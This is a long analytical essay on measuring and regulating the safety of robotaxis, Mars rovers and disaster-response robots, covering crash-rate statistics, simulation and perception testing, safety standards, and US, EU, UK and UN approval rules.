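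Whether that is good depends on how often people would have crashed on the same streets. Tesla estimates from local police data that they would have had 9.1 injury crashes, according to the Russian article *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026). Two other human crash rates are available for Austin, where Tesla's cars drove 68 per cent of the miles. Waymo's benchmark for the city includes an allowance for injuries that nobody reported to the police. The rate in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), has no such allowance.

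| Human benchmark | Injury crashes per million miles | Expected in 3.11 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate | 2.9 | 9.1 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Waymo's, for Austin | 3.25 | 10.1 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Teoh and colleagues', for Austin | 1.42 | 4.4 | 1 in 83 |

Tesla's limit of 0.96 is below all three rates in the table, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the clean record. It is less certain that the cars and the human drivers faced similar conditions. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that Tesla keeps the service to low-speed streets and parking lots within a fixed area. Tesla also left out all miles with a safety monitor in the car. This is reasonable because a monitor can prevent crashes, but Tesla may have removed the monitors first where the driving was easiest. If people driving the same streets at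 the same times had fewer than 0.96 injury crashes per million miles, the record would no longer show that Tesla's cars are safer. A rate that low is possible on easy streets, though it is about a third below the lowest in the table.

The record is even weaker evidence about other kinds of harm. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had 4.1 crashes that set off airbags over the same distance, so their chance of having none was 1.7 per cent. They would have hit only about 0.5 pedestrians or cyclists on average, so their chance of hitting none was roughly 60 per cent.

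Tesla had even less evidence three months earlier, in July, when Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reported the company's claim. Even if "notable" had covered every injury, the upper limit on the injury rate would have been 7.9 per million miles, far above any of the human rates. An analysis on the website Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 34.8 per cent chance of the same result, which is correct if humans have about 2.8 crashes per million miles.

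A bad comparison can also make robotaxis look too dangerous. Fortune (2026) relayed an estimate by Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The estimate was based on about 14 crashes, including one in which a car backed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which few people would report. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22 per cent of the driverless-car crashes they examined were serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, three crashes would remain, or one every 265,000 miles, and the fourfold gap would disappear. But three crashes are too few to show that the cars were as safe as human drivers.

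On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had surpassed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this total included supervised driving. Without that information and a count of injuries over the same miles, the larger number cannot tighten the limit.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

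Waymo has driven far more miles and recorded enough crashes to estimate a crash rate instead of only an upper limit. Its latest comparison covers driving up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer |
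| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, and in about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with 1,024 expected. The 95 per cent intervals calculated from these counts are 85 to 99 per cent for the reduction in serious-injury or fatal crashes and 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction in all injury crashes, so random error is no longer the main concern.

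The benchmark matters more, because Waymo has to make several choices to make human driving comparable to its own. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

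The choice of area can matter even more. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90 per cent below its own benchmark but 47 per cent below theirs. The second comparison understates Waymo's advantage, because Waymo has to report injuries that the police never record. Waymo's rate is lower than both benchmarks, but the size of the difference in a single city depends heavily on which one is used.

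A simpler mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the second figure. A fleet as safe as human drivers would look over 70 per cent worse if it were compared with the first.

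Waymo's employees developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data. The IIHS study provides a check from outside the company. Insurers fund the IIHS and have an interest in knowing the true crash rate. But the study isn't wholly independent of Waymo, because the mileage comes from the company and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. The IIHS study was still a preprint in July 2026.

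Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They read each description and, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They counted "maybe" as "yes", which makes the robotaxis' record look worse.

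That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million on the same types of road in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75. For crashes with injuries, it was 81 per cent lower.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement, since they excluded 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes as too minor. If they had counted them all, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million, well above the human rate. But Waymo would match the human rate only if about 139 of those crashes had been wrongly excluded. Across all companies, police involvement appears in the reports of 16 per cent of the excluded crashes. Adding back that share of Waymo's exclusions would bring its total to 113 crashes, a rate still 44 per cent below the human one, so the overall finding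 seems sound.

The results for single cities are less reliable. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 0.4 and 13 crashes per million miles.

Part of the reduction in injuries is due to empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt, rather than to driving skill. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes, so empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

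The remaining injury crashes are unevenly spread. Waymo's cars had 15 at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, and 88 rear-end crashes, compared with a benchmark of 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. In Teoh and colleagues' data, other vehicles usually hit the Waymo car in such crashes. The Waymo car may still be partly to blame if it braked in a way the driver behind did not expect.

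### Why a count of crashes means little without miles

According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo's vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 as of 19 November. Waymo also runs by far the largest fleet. Its June 2026 edition lists 58 million more driverless miles in its two Californian markets than its December 2025 edition. At that pace, Waymo would have driven about 104 million miles there in 2026 by 19 November, which gives a rate of roughly five crashes per million miles.

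The other companies' 36 crashes would match that rate if they had driven 7 million miles in total. If they drove less, they crashed more often per mile than Waymo. Many of the crashes did little damage. In 41 per cent of the collisions that Waymo reports to NHTSA, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

### What an average crash rate leaves out

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets because the company says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical test. Waymo therefore can't use it to answer California's complaint about the cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Potter notes that Waymo has cited the 95 and 82 per cent reductions in earlier disputes.

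A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance but hits no one lowers the crash rate, because it adds miles to the record without adding a crash. Streetsblog USA makes a similar point about cars that block bike lanes.

Failures caused by the same event also provide less evidence than independent failures. If 12 failures are independent, the random error in the count is about 29 per cent (1 / √12), but if they came from four cars failing at each of three closed lanes, the error is about 58 per cent (1 / √3). For a disaster that affects a whole city, the sample size is the number of such disasters, so millions of miles driven on ordinary days give almost no information about how a fleet would cope with an earthquake.

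The software also changes as the cars accumulate miles. Waymo combines data from all versions since the service began, because splitting it would leave too few crashes for each. In the first half of 2026 the cars drove about 3.5 million miles a week. At that mileage, if a new release doubled the rate of crashes with any injury, the number would rise from about two a week to nearly five, and engineers would notice within weeks. If a release doubled the rate of crashes with serious injuries, the number would rise from one about every six months to one every three months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software before the change became clear.

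### Disengagements

Before robotaxis had many driverless miles, journalists often ranked companies by disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from the software. California has collected these figures since 2014. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) states that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies.

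The disengagement rate depends on the safety driver and the route as well as the car. A cautious driver who takes over at the first doubt produces more disengagements than one who waits, even in identical cars. A company whose drivers take over once in 5,000 miles in a crowded city centre may have better software than one whose drivers take over once in 20,000 miles on empty suburban roads. A company can also improve its rate by avoiding the situations it would learn most from. California's disengagement reports leave out simulation, testing in other states and any service under a deployment permit, which includes most of Waymo's driving in the state.

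The DMV has proposed replacing disengagements with events that depend less on a safety driver's judgement. Companies would report traffic violations, system failures, immobilised cars, hard braking and miles driven. A count of immobilised cars would have reflected the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which hardly changed the crash rate. Hard braking would count if a car slowed by at least 3 metres per second at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or above. That measure will need care, because a car should brake hard to avoid a child, and companies trying to lower the number might make their cars brake too gently.

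### Simulation and the search for rare crashes

Simulation lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation without endangering anyone. But serious failures are also rare in a simulator that copies ordinary traffic. If a crash happens in one encounter in a million, engineers need about 100 million simulated encounters to see 100 crashes and estimate the rate to within about 10 per cent.

Importance sampling reduces this by simulating the dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Each crash counts with a weight of

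w = p / q

where p is how often its situation occurs in real traffic and q is how often it occurs in the simulation. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a van in one encounter in 10,000, and the car might hit one in 100 of those who do. The true rate is then one in a million. If engineers make the pedestrian step out in half of the runs, 20,000 runs produce about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million again, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

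Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations. They reported that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They also used the method on a test track, where a real car reacted to virtual vehicles.

The estimate is only as accurate as the value of p. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low. A situation that nobody put into the simulator contributes nothing to the estimate, however many times the engineers run it. The same limit applied to the virtual rover JPL used to check the drives planned with Claude.

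A simulated situation may play out differently on a real road. A car at 15 metres per second needs about 14 metres to stop if the friction coefficient is 0.8, but 23 metres if it is 0.5, as it might be on a wet road. If a pedestrian is 18 metres away, a simulator that uses 0.8 will show the car stopping in time, but on the wet road the car would hit the person at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). Engineers can look for such errors by replaying recorded events in the simulator and checking whether the simulated car does what the real one did, but this only tests the simulator in situations close to the recorded ones.

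Waymo has used simulation to study fatal crashes, for which it lacks road data. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The first result is not surprising, since software that keeps to the speed limit and cannot drive drunk would not start most fatal crashes. The second is more informative, although the company was again testing its own product.

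### Spoiling the pictures on purpose

Researchers can test perception software on its own by degrading its input. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues tested 33 models that turn camera images into a map of the car's surroundings. They added eight kinds of disturbance, each at three levels of severity, to a standard set of driving scenes. The disturbances included fog, snow, darkness, motion blur and a camera that had stopped working.

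A model's resilience to a disturbance is its average score on the degraded images as a share of its score on the clean ones:

resilience = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / (3 · s(clean))

If a model scores 50 on clean images and 45, 35 and 25 at the three levels, its resilience is 70 per cent. The ratio needs to be read together with the scores, because a model that scores 10 on everything has a resilience of 100 per cent even though it is useless.

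Models that did better on clean images generally also did better on degraded ones, but the share of performance they kept varied considerably. Using several successive images helped, probably because an object unclear in one may be visible in another. Models that combine cameras with lidar lost most of their accuracy when the lidar was switched off, but much less when the cameras were. Having two kinds of sensor therefore does not guarantee that either can replace the other, which matters for the argument that redundant sensors make a car safer.

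The disturbances were artificial. Digital fog can make an image paler without reproducing headlight glare or water on the lens, and people drive differently in real fog. The test can show that a model is fragile, but a good score does not prove that the model would work on a foggy road.

### Rehearsing Mars on Earth

Rover teams test on artificial terrain because they can't drive millions of test miles. At JPL, engineers drive full-size copies of the rovers over rocks, slopes and sand in an outdoor area called the Mars Yard. They use the copies to find faults in the software and mechanisms before sending a command to Mars.

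Martian gravity is harder to reproduce. It is only 38 per cent as strong as Earth's, so a copy of a rover with the same mass presses on the ground 2.6 times as hard here as the original does on Mars. For driving tests, JPL also built Scarecrow, a stripped-down rover that weighs about as much on Earth as Curiosity does on Mars. But the sand under it still has its full Earth weight, which packs the grains together more firmly than on Mars. A test with the right rover weight can therefore overstate how well the wheels will grip.

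When Spirit was stuck at Troy in 2009, engineers practised the escape with test rovers in a sandbox filled with a mixture of fine powders that behaved like the loose soil. The rehearsal helped them choose manoeuvres, but Spirit never got out. The engineers had to infer the soil's properties from pictures and from how the wheels moved, and testing with a copy of the rover couldn't remove the uncertainty in those estimates.

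### Wooden rubble for response robots

Fire services need a way to compare robots before buying one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has developed test courses for this, and the standards organisation ASTM International publishes them. Separate tests cover climbing stairs, crossing gaps, reading small signs through the robot's camera and keeping radio contact behind walls. Most use cheap materials such as plywood, so a fire service can build its own copy and get comparable results.

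The stepfield test, ASTM E2828, imitates rubble. It goes roughly as follows.

1. **Build the terrain.** The crew packs square wooden posts, about 10 centimetres wide, into a frame. The posts have different heights and form a repeating pattern of ridges and hollows.
2. **Separate the operator.** The operator sits where they can neither see nor hear the robot and has to rely on its cameras.
3. **Drive laps.** The robot follows a set path over the posts again and again.
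4. **Record failures.** If it gets stuck, tips over or needs someone to touch it, that repetition counts as a failure.
5. **Score it.** The result is the number of successful repetitions and the average time for each.

The usual target is at least 80 per cent reliability with at least 80 per cent confidence. A robot can meet it with no failures in 10 repetitions, at most one in 20, or at most three in 30. The reasoning is the same as for the crash limit. A robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance (0.8¹⁰) of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten straight successes give 89 per cent confidence that it is at least 80 per cent reliable. At 95 per cent confidence, the same ten successes show only that it is at least 74 per cent reliable.

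An 80 per cent success rate is a modest target for a search, because a robot that has to cross five patches of rubble, with an 80 per cent chance at each, will reach the end only about one time in three. Few services could run the roughly 300 repetitions without a failure needed to show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence.

The test measures the robot and its operator together. That is useful because human error causes many failures in the field, but a poor score may come from an inexperienced operator rather than a poor robot. Having several people drive the same robot would separate the operator's effect from the robot's. Operators can also train on the course.

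However, wooden posts don't move, and they are usually dry and well lit. The robots in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge also faced slippery rock and passages that closed behind them. A fire service could get closer to those conditions by wetting the posts, turning off the lights or delaying the video, and then recording how much the score drops from the standard course.

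## Who approves deployment and who answers for failures

A fire service can test a robot on wooden posts before buying it, but nobody has to approve the robot before it enters a collapsed building. New rover software goes through several reviews inside NASA. A robotaxi company needs permits in California, but the federal government does not check its driving software in advance.

These arrangements partly reflect who bears the risk. If a software update disables Perseverance, NASA loses its mission and taxpayers lose their money, but nobody gets hurt. The launch needed a separate nuclear-safety review because an accident could have scattered plutonium. A robotaxi company puts pedestrians and cyclists at risk without their consent, as well as the passengers who chose to ride. A disaster robot can harm the people it is meant to help if it blocks a passage or holds up a search, though it may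 also be a trapped person's best chance of rescue.

### Safety cases and three standards

A safety case is an argument that a machine is safe enough for a stated use. It divides that broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. To claim that a robotaxi can drive safely in fog, for example, a company might argue that the car measures visibility correctly, that it slows down enough to stop within the distance it can see, and that its brakes work. A reviewer can then question a particular step, perhaps because all the fog tests took place in daylight. But small doubts add up in a long argument. A reviewer who is 95 per cent confident in each of ten independent steps should be only about 60 per cent confident that all ten are right.

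Three standards cover different parts of such an argument.

| Standard | Subject | Example in fog |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by malfunctions | A lens heater fails and the camera mists over |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without any malfunction | The camera works, but the fog hides a pedestrian |
| UL 4600 | The safety case as a whole | An assessor asks why anyone should believe the car can handle fog |

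Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily a driver could prevent the harm. A driverless car has no one to step in, which raises the rating. At the highest rating, the target for random hardware failures is fewer than one in 100 million hours of driving for each hazard. A fleet of 4,500 cars driving 16 hours a day covers about 26 million hours a year, so at that limit it would have one such failure roughly every four years for each hazard.

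ISO 21448 is more relevant to most of the robotaxi failures of 2025 and 2026, in which the hardware worked. A hypothetical case involving fog shows how engineers apply the standard.

1. **Describe the function.** The car drives at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). It starts braking half a second after it detects a pedestrian and slows at 5 m/s², so it needs 30 metres to stop.
2. **Find the hazard.** In clear air the car detects a pedestrian 80 metres away, but in thick fog only 20 metres away. Every part works as designed, and the car still hits the person at 10 metres per second.
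3. **Change the design.** Engineers make the car slow to 10 metres per second in thick fog, which cuts its stopping distance to 15 metres. They could also exclude fog from its operational design domain, but the car would still have to recognise fog.
4. **Test the known hazard.** They repeat the test by day and by night, with pedestrians in dark and pale clothing.
5. **Search for unknown hazards.** On a test drive, they discover that the car takes two seconds to register a sudden fog bank. It travels 30 metres in that time without slowing, so they return to step 3.
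6. **Judge what remains.** They decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and keep checking it once the cars are in service.

Engineers cannot tell when the fifth step is complete, because they cannot know how many hazards they have yet to find. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's cameras in glare and dust concerns one such hazard.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman was the principal author of UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020. It lists many topics that a safety case must address or justify omitting. It also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements in service that show whether the safety case still holds, such as how often a car detects an object later than its designers assumed. The standard sets no maximum crash rate, so a company can follow it and still be wrong about how safe its cars are.

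### Federal practice in the United States

A manufacturer must certify that a motor vehicle meets federal safety standards, or obtain an exemption, before the vehicle can be sold for use on American roads, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors, but not how well software drives, so a company can install driving software in an ordinary car without federal approval.

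Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox needed an exemption from federal standards because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox had first certified the vehicle itself, and NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 into whether it met the standards, Just Auto reported. In July 2026, NHTSA exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, and NHTSA can adjust the operating conditions as the technology matures. Zoox faces closer federal oversight than Waymo because its vehicle lacks these controls, although the quality of the driving software matters far more to pedestrians.

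If a defect appears later, the manufacturer files a recall, as Waymo did over school buses and freeway roadworks. This system lets companies introduce improvements quickly and requires few government inspectors. But a recall comes only after a defect has appeared, often on public roads, and NHTSA depends heavily on the company's own account of the cause.

NHTSA plans to add performance standards for how automated vehicles drive. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million research partnership with an industry consortium to gather data for the standards. The Office of Management and Budget's listing in the federal regulatory agenda put the rule at its earliest stage, with a first request for public comment due in October 2026. NHTSA would then still have to issue a formal proposal and a final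 rule. In August, the law firm Sidley described the standards' content and timing as an open question in *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In June, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The agenda says the tests must be objective, practicable and repeatable. Those requirements are easy to meet when testing brakes but hard to meet when testing judgement in unusual situations. If NHTSA publishes the exact scenes, companies can tune their software to pass them, but if it varies the scenes, the same car might pass one test and fail the next. One solution would be to publish the rules for generating scenes and require a minimum success rate over several hundred generated scenes.

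Congress could change the system sooner. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has asked it to create a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws and to make safety management systems mandatory, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a House bill building on NHTSA's July letter about first responders would give the agency two years to set minimum standards for how the cars behave around emergency crews. An association of truck drivers has warned against relying on "unverified assurances from industry", according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026).

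### California's rules of April 2026

California reviews robotaxis before they enter service. Under rules finalized on 28 April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry the public commercially. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

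The mileage requirement can expose only very poor systems. After 100,000 miles without an injury, the true rate could still be 30 injury crashes per million miles, about eight times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The DMV therefore has to rely mainly on the safety case that companies must now submit. The safety case must address at least 14 areas, and the DMV will evaluate its substance, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). By contrast, NHTSA has invited companies for years to publish voluntary self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on.

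California's review has limits too. Companies submit a description of the safety case and its evidence, but not all the evidence, which the DMV says could be highly technical and voluminous. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV says that no single standard covers these systems, so companies have to state which standards and methods they used. The DMV must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define. The application fee is $3,275. If a qualified reviewer costs $100 an hour, that would pay for only about 33 hours to review a long technical argument.

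The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also lists seven changes that require a new application, including new areas, new types of road and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. Software updates are not on the list, so a release like the one in August 2025, after which Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses, would need approval only if it also made one of the listed changes. Requiring approval for every update would delay fixes as well as updates that introduce faults. A better rule might cover only updates that change how cars predict or respond to other road users, with an exception for urgent fixes.

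Once cars are in service, the DMV can restrict where, when and in what weather they drive, reduce the fleet or require a person on board. These limits can take effect immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard, and the DMV used this power to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026. The rules also let it immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving technology. Waymo's closed-lane recall covered its whole fleet and still had no remedy at the end of November. The DMV could apparently have stopped all of the company's driverless cars in the state, but a freeway ban deals with the known danger while leaving most of the service running.

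Since 1 July, police have also been able to send a company a "notice of AV noncompliance" when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond. The DMV then decides what the company must correct, and can restrict or suspend its permit if the problem continues, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Unlike a ticket for a human driver, a notice can lead to a correction in all of the manufacturer's cars.

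The industry's trade group praised the rules as a "clear, workable path", while State Senator Dave Cortese called the cars "unfinished technology" and proposed limiting how many each remote operator may monitor (CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*). The Teamsters union has sued to block the part of the rules that allows driverless heavy trucks (CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026).

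### Approval in advance in Europe and under UN rules

In the European Union, a national authority, rather than the manufacturer, has to approve each type of car before it goes on sale. A 2022 regulation extended this requirement to fully automated vehicles, initially with a limit of 1,500 of each type a year. The authority checks the company's safety management and technical evidence, and the vehicle has to pass tests.

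Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, and vehicles without a responsible person on board need a licensed operator. In 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

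The Tempe crash of 2018 shows why naming a responsible company matters. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator in the car pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A driverless car has no operator to charge. After a Cruise car dragged a woman in San Francisco in 2023, the company admitted submitting a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report alone.

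The global rules that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 combine an audit of the company's safety management with a safety case, tests and reporting from vehicles in service. For countries that approve vehicles in advance, regulations normally take effect at least six months after adoption, so approvals under the new regulation could begin in early 2027 at the earliest. The United States does not belong to the agreement behind advance approval but to a parallel one that is also compatible with self-certification, and it would have to write the UN rules into its own law.

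Advance approval makes a company explain its system before anyone gets hurt, and an independent examiner may notice faults its engineers missed. But examiners see only one version of the software, and many faults appear only in rare situations or, like Waymo's school-bus fault, after later updates. European rules partly address this by requiring manufacturers to check whether an update affects anything the authority has approved, though this check can miss side effects the manufacturer doesn't foresee.

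### How NASA reviews rover software

No outside regulator approves a rover's driving software. Engineers at JPL test a new version in simulation and on the rover's twin on Earth, and other specialists review the results. NASA also has a group in West Virginia that checks software for its most important missions and does not report to the project's managers. After getting approval to send the software to Mars, the team usually introduces a new function in stages, starting where an error would do little harm.

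Internal review can miss simple errors. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program gave the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds and another treated the figures as newton-seconds, an error of a factor of 4.45. Navigators noticed signs of trouble during the flight, but the project did not resolve them in time. Reviewers of Spirit's software also missed the growing file directory that nearly ended the mission.

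Robotaxi companies could copy much of this procedure, including the separate reviewers and the gradual introduction, but not NASA's incentives. The people who approve rover software lose their own mission if they are wrong, and they usually lose only science time if they spend another week checking. A robotaxi company that waits loses revenue, while some of the harm from a hasty release falls on people outside the company.

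### Who decides at a disaster

At an American disaster site, the incident commander, the official in charge of the response, decides who and what may enter. Drones must also follow aviation rules, but ground robots need no comparable approval. The commander can consult a robot's scores from NIST's test courses, but those scores don't determine whether to use it. Murphy warns against relying on tests in plywood copies of the last disaster, which are poor substitutes for real rubble and slurry.

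Commanders rarely have time to study a safety case and may never have seen the robot before, so they have to rely on its team to say honestly what it can do. Murphy's rule for such teams, she told Uncrewed Systems Technology, is "you must not make things worse," which normally excludes untried robots. She made an exception at the Crandall Canyon mine for a robot that had to slide down a pile of drilling debris at the bottom of the borehole and cross shallow water mixed with drilling fluid.

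Her reason for the exception, that the parts were proven, is incomplete because a new combination of proven parts can still fail. A stronger reason is that no person could have gone down the narrow borehole, so the robot did not replace a better method. The main danger was that it would get stuck and block a hole that rescuers also needed for microphones and air samplers. Even without technical knowledge, a commander can take a minute to ask what happens to the search if the robot stops and never moves again.

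Murphy also doesn't want to wait for perfect rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, she says, people wanted standards for ground robots before using them, and work on those standards was still going on in early 2025. "At some point, you've just got to start using them," she says. Her two views are compatible if crews first gain experience in exercises and on low-risk jobs, such as inspecting a building after everyone is out, so that they know the robot's weaknesses before a survivor depends on it.

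### The argument over when to deploy

People who favour early deployment of robotaxis argue that delay leads to avoidable deaths if the cars are safer on average. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo's cars drive about 182 million miles a year. If people drove those miles instead, the company's benchmark implies about 560 more injury crashes a year, including about 36 with a serious injury or death. The harm would be as real as any caused by a robotaxi, although nobody could identify which victims the cars would have spared.

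The best reply is that this argument assumes the cars are safer than human drivers, which a new company has yet to show. Waymo can make the argument because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, but a competitor with 100,000 test miles has too little evidence, and its cars may turn out to be worse than human drivers. Waymo's figures are a reason not to shut down its whole service, but they don't justify keeping its cars on freeways where they enter closed lanes.

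Those who want safety proven in advance object that deployment makes the public part of the test. Pedestrians cannot opt out, and the company collects fares while withholding some of the data that outsiders need to judge the danger. New drugs must be tested on volunteers before they go on sale.

Nobody can fully prove that a self-driving car is safe before it is deployed. As Kalra and Paddock showed, the test driving would take too many years, and the software would change many times in that period. Society also lets teenagers drive after a short test, although new drivers are known to crash more often. If regulators insisted on statistical proof before deployment, they would in effect ban the cars, including any that would save lives.

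The two sides are closer on how fast a fleet should grow. If a fleet has driven n miles without a serious injury, its true serious-injury rate is at most 3 / n per mile by the usual 95 per cent standard, so another n miles should cause no more than three serious injuries on average. A regulator could let a company double its total mileage after each stage without a serious injury, and the expected harm at every stage would stay within that limit. Starting from California's 100,000 test miles, 12 doublings would bring the total to about 410 million.

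This works only if the next miles resemble the previous ones. When a company moves to a new type of road or makes a major change to its software, it should return to a small fleet, because its earlier record no longer applies. Under such a rule, Waymo could not have used its long record on city streets to justify starting freeway service with a large fleet. It would first have had to build a separate record on freeways, including at closed lanes.
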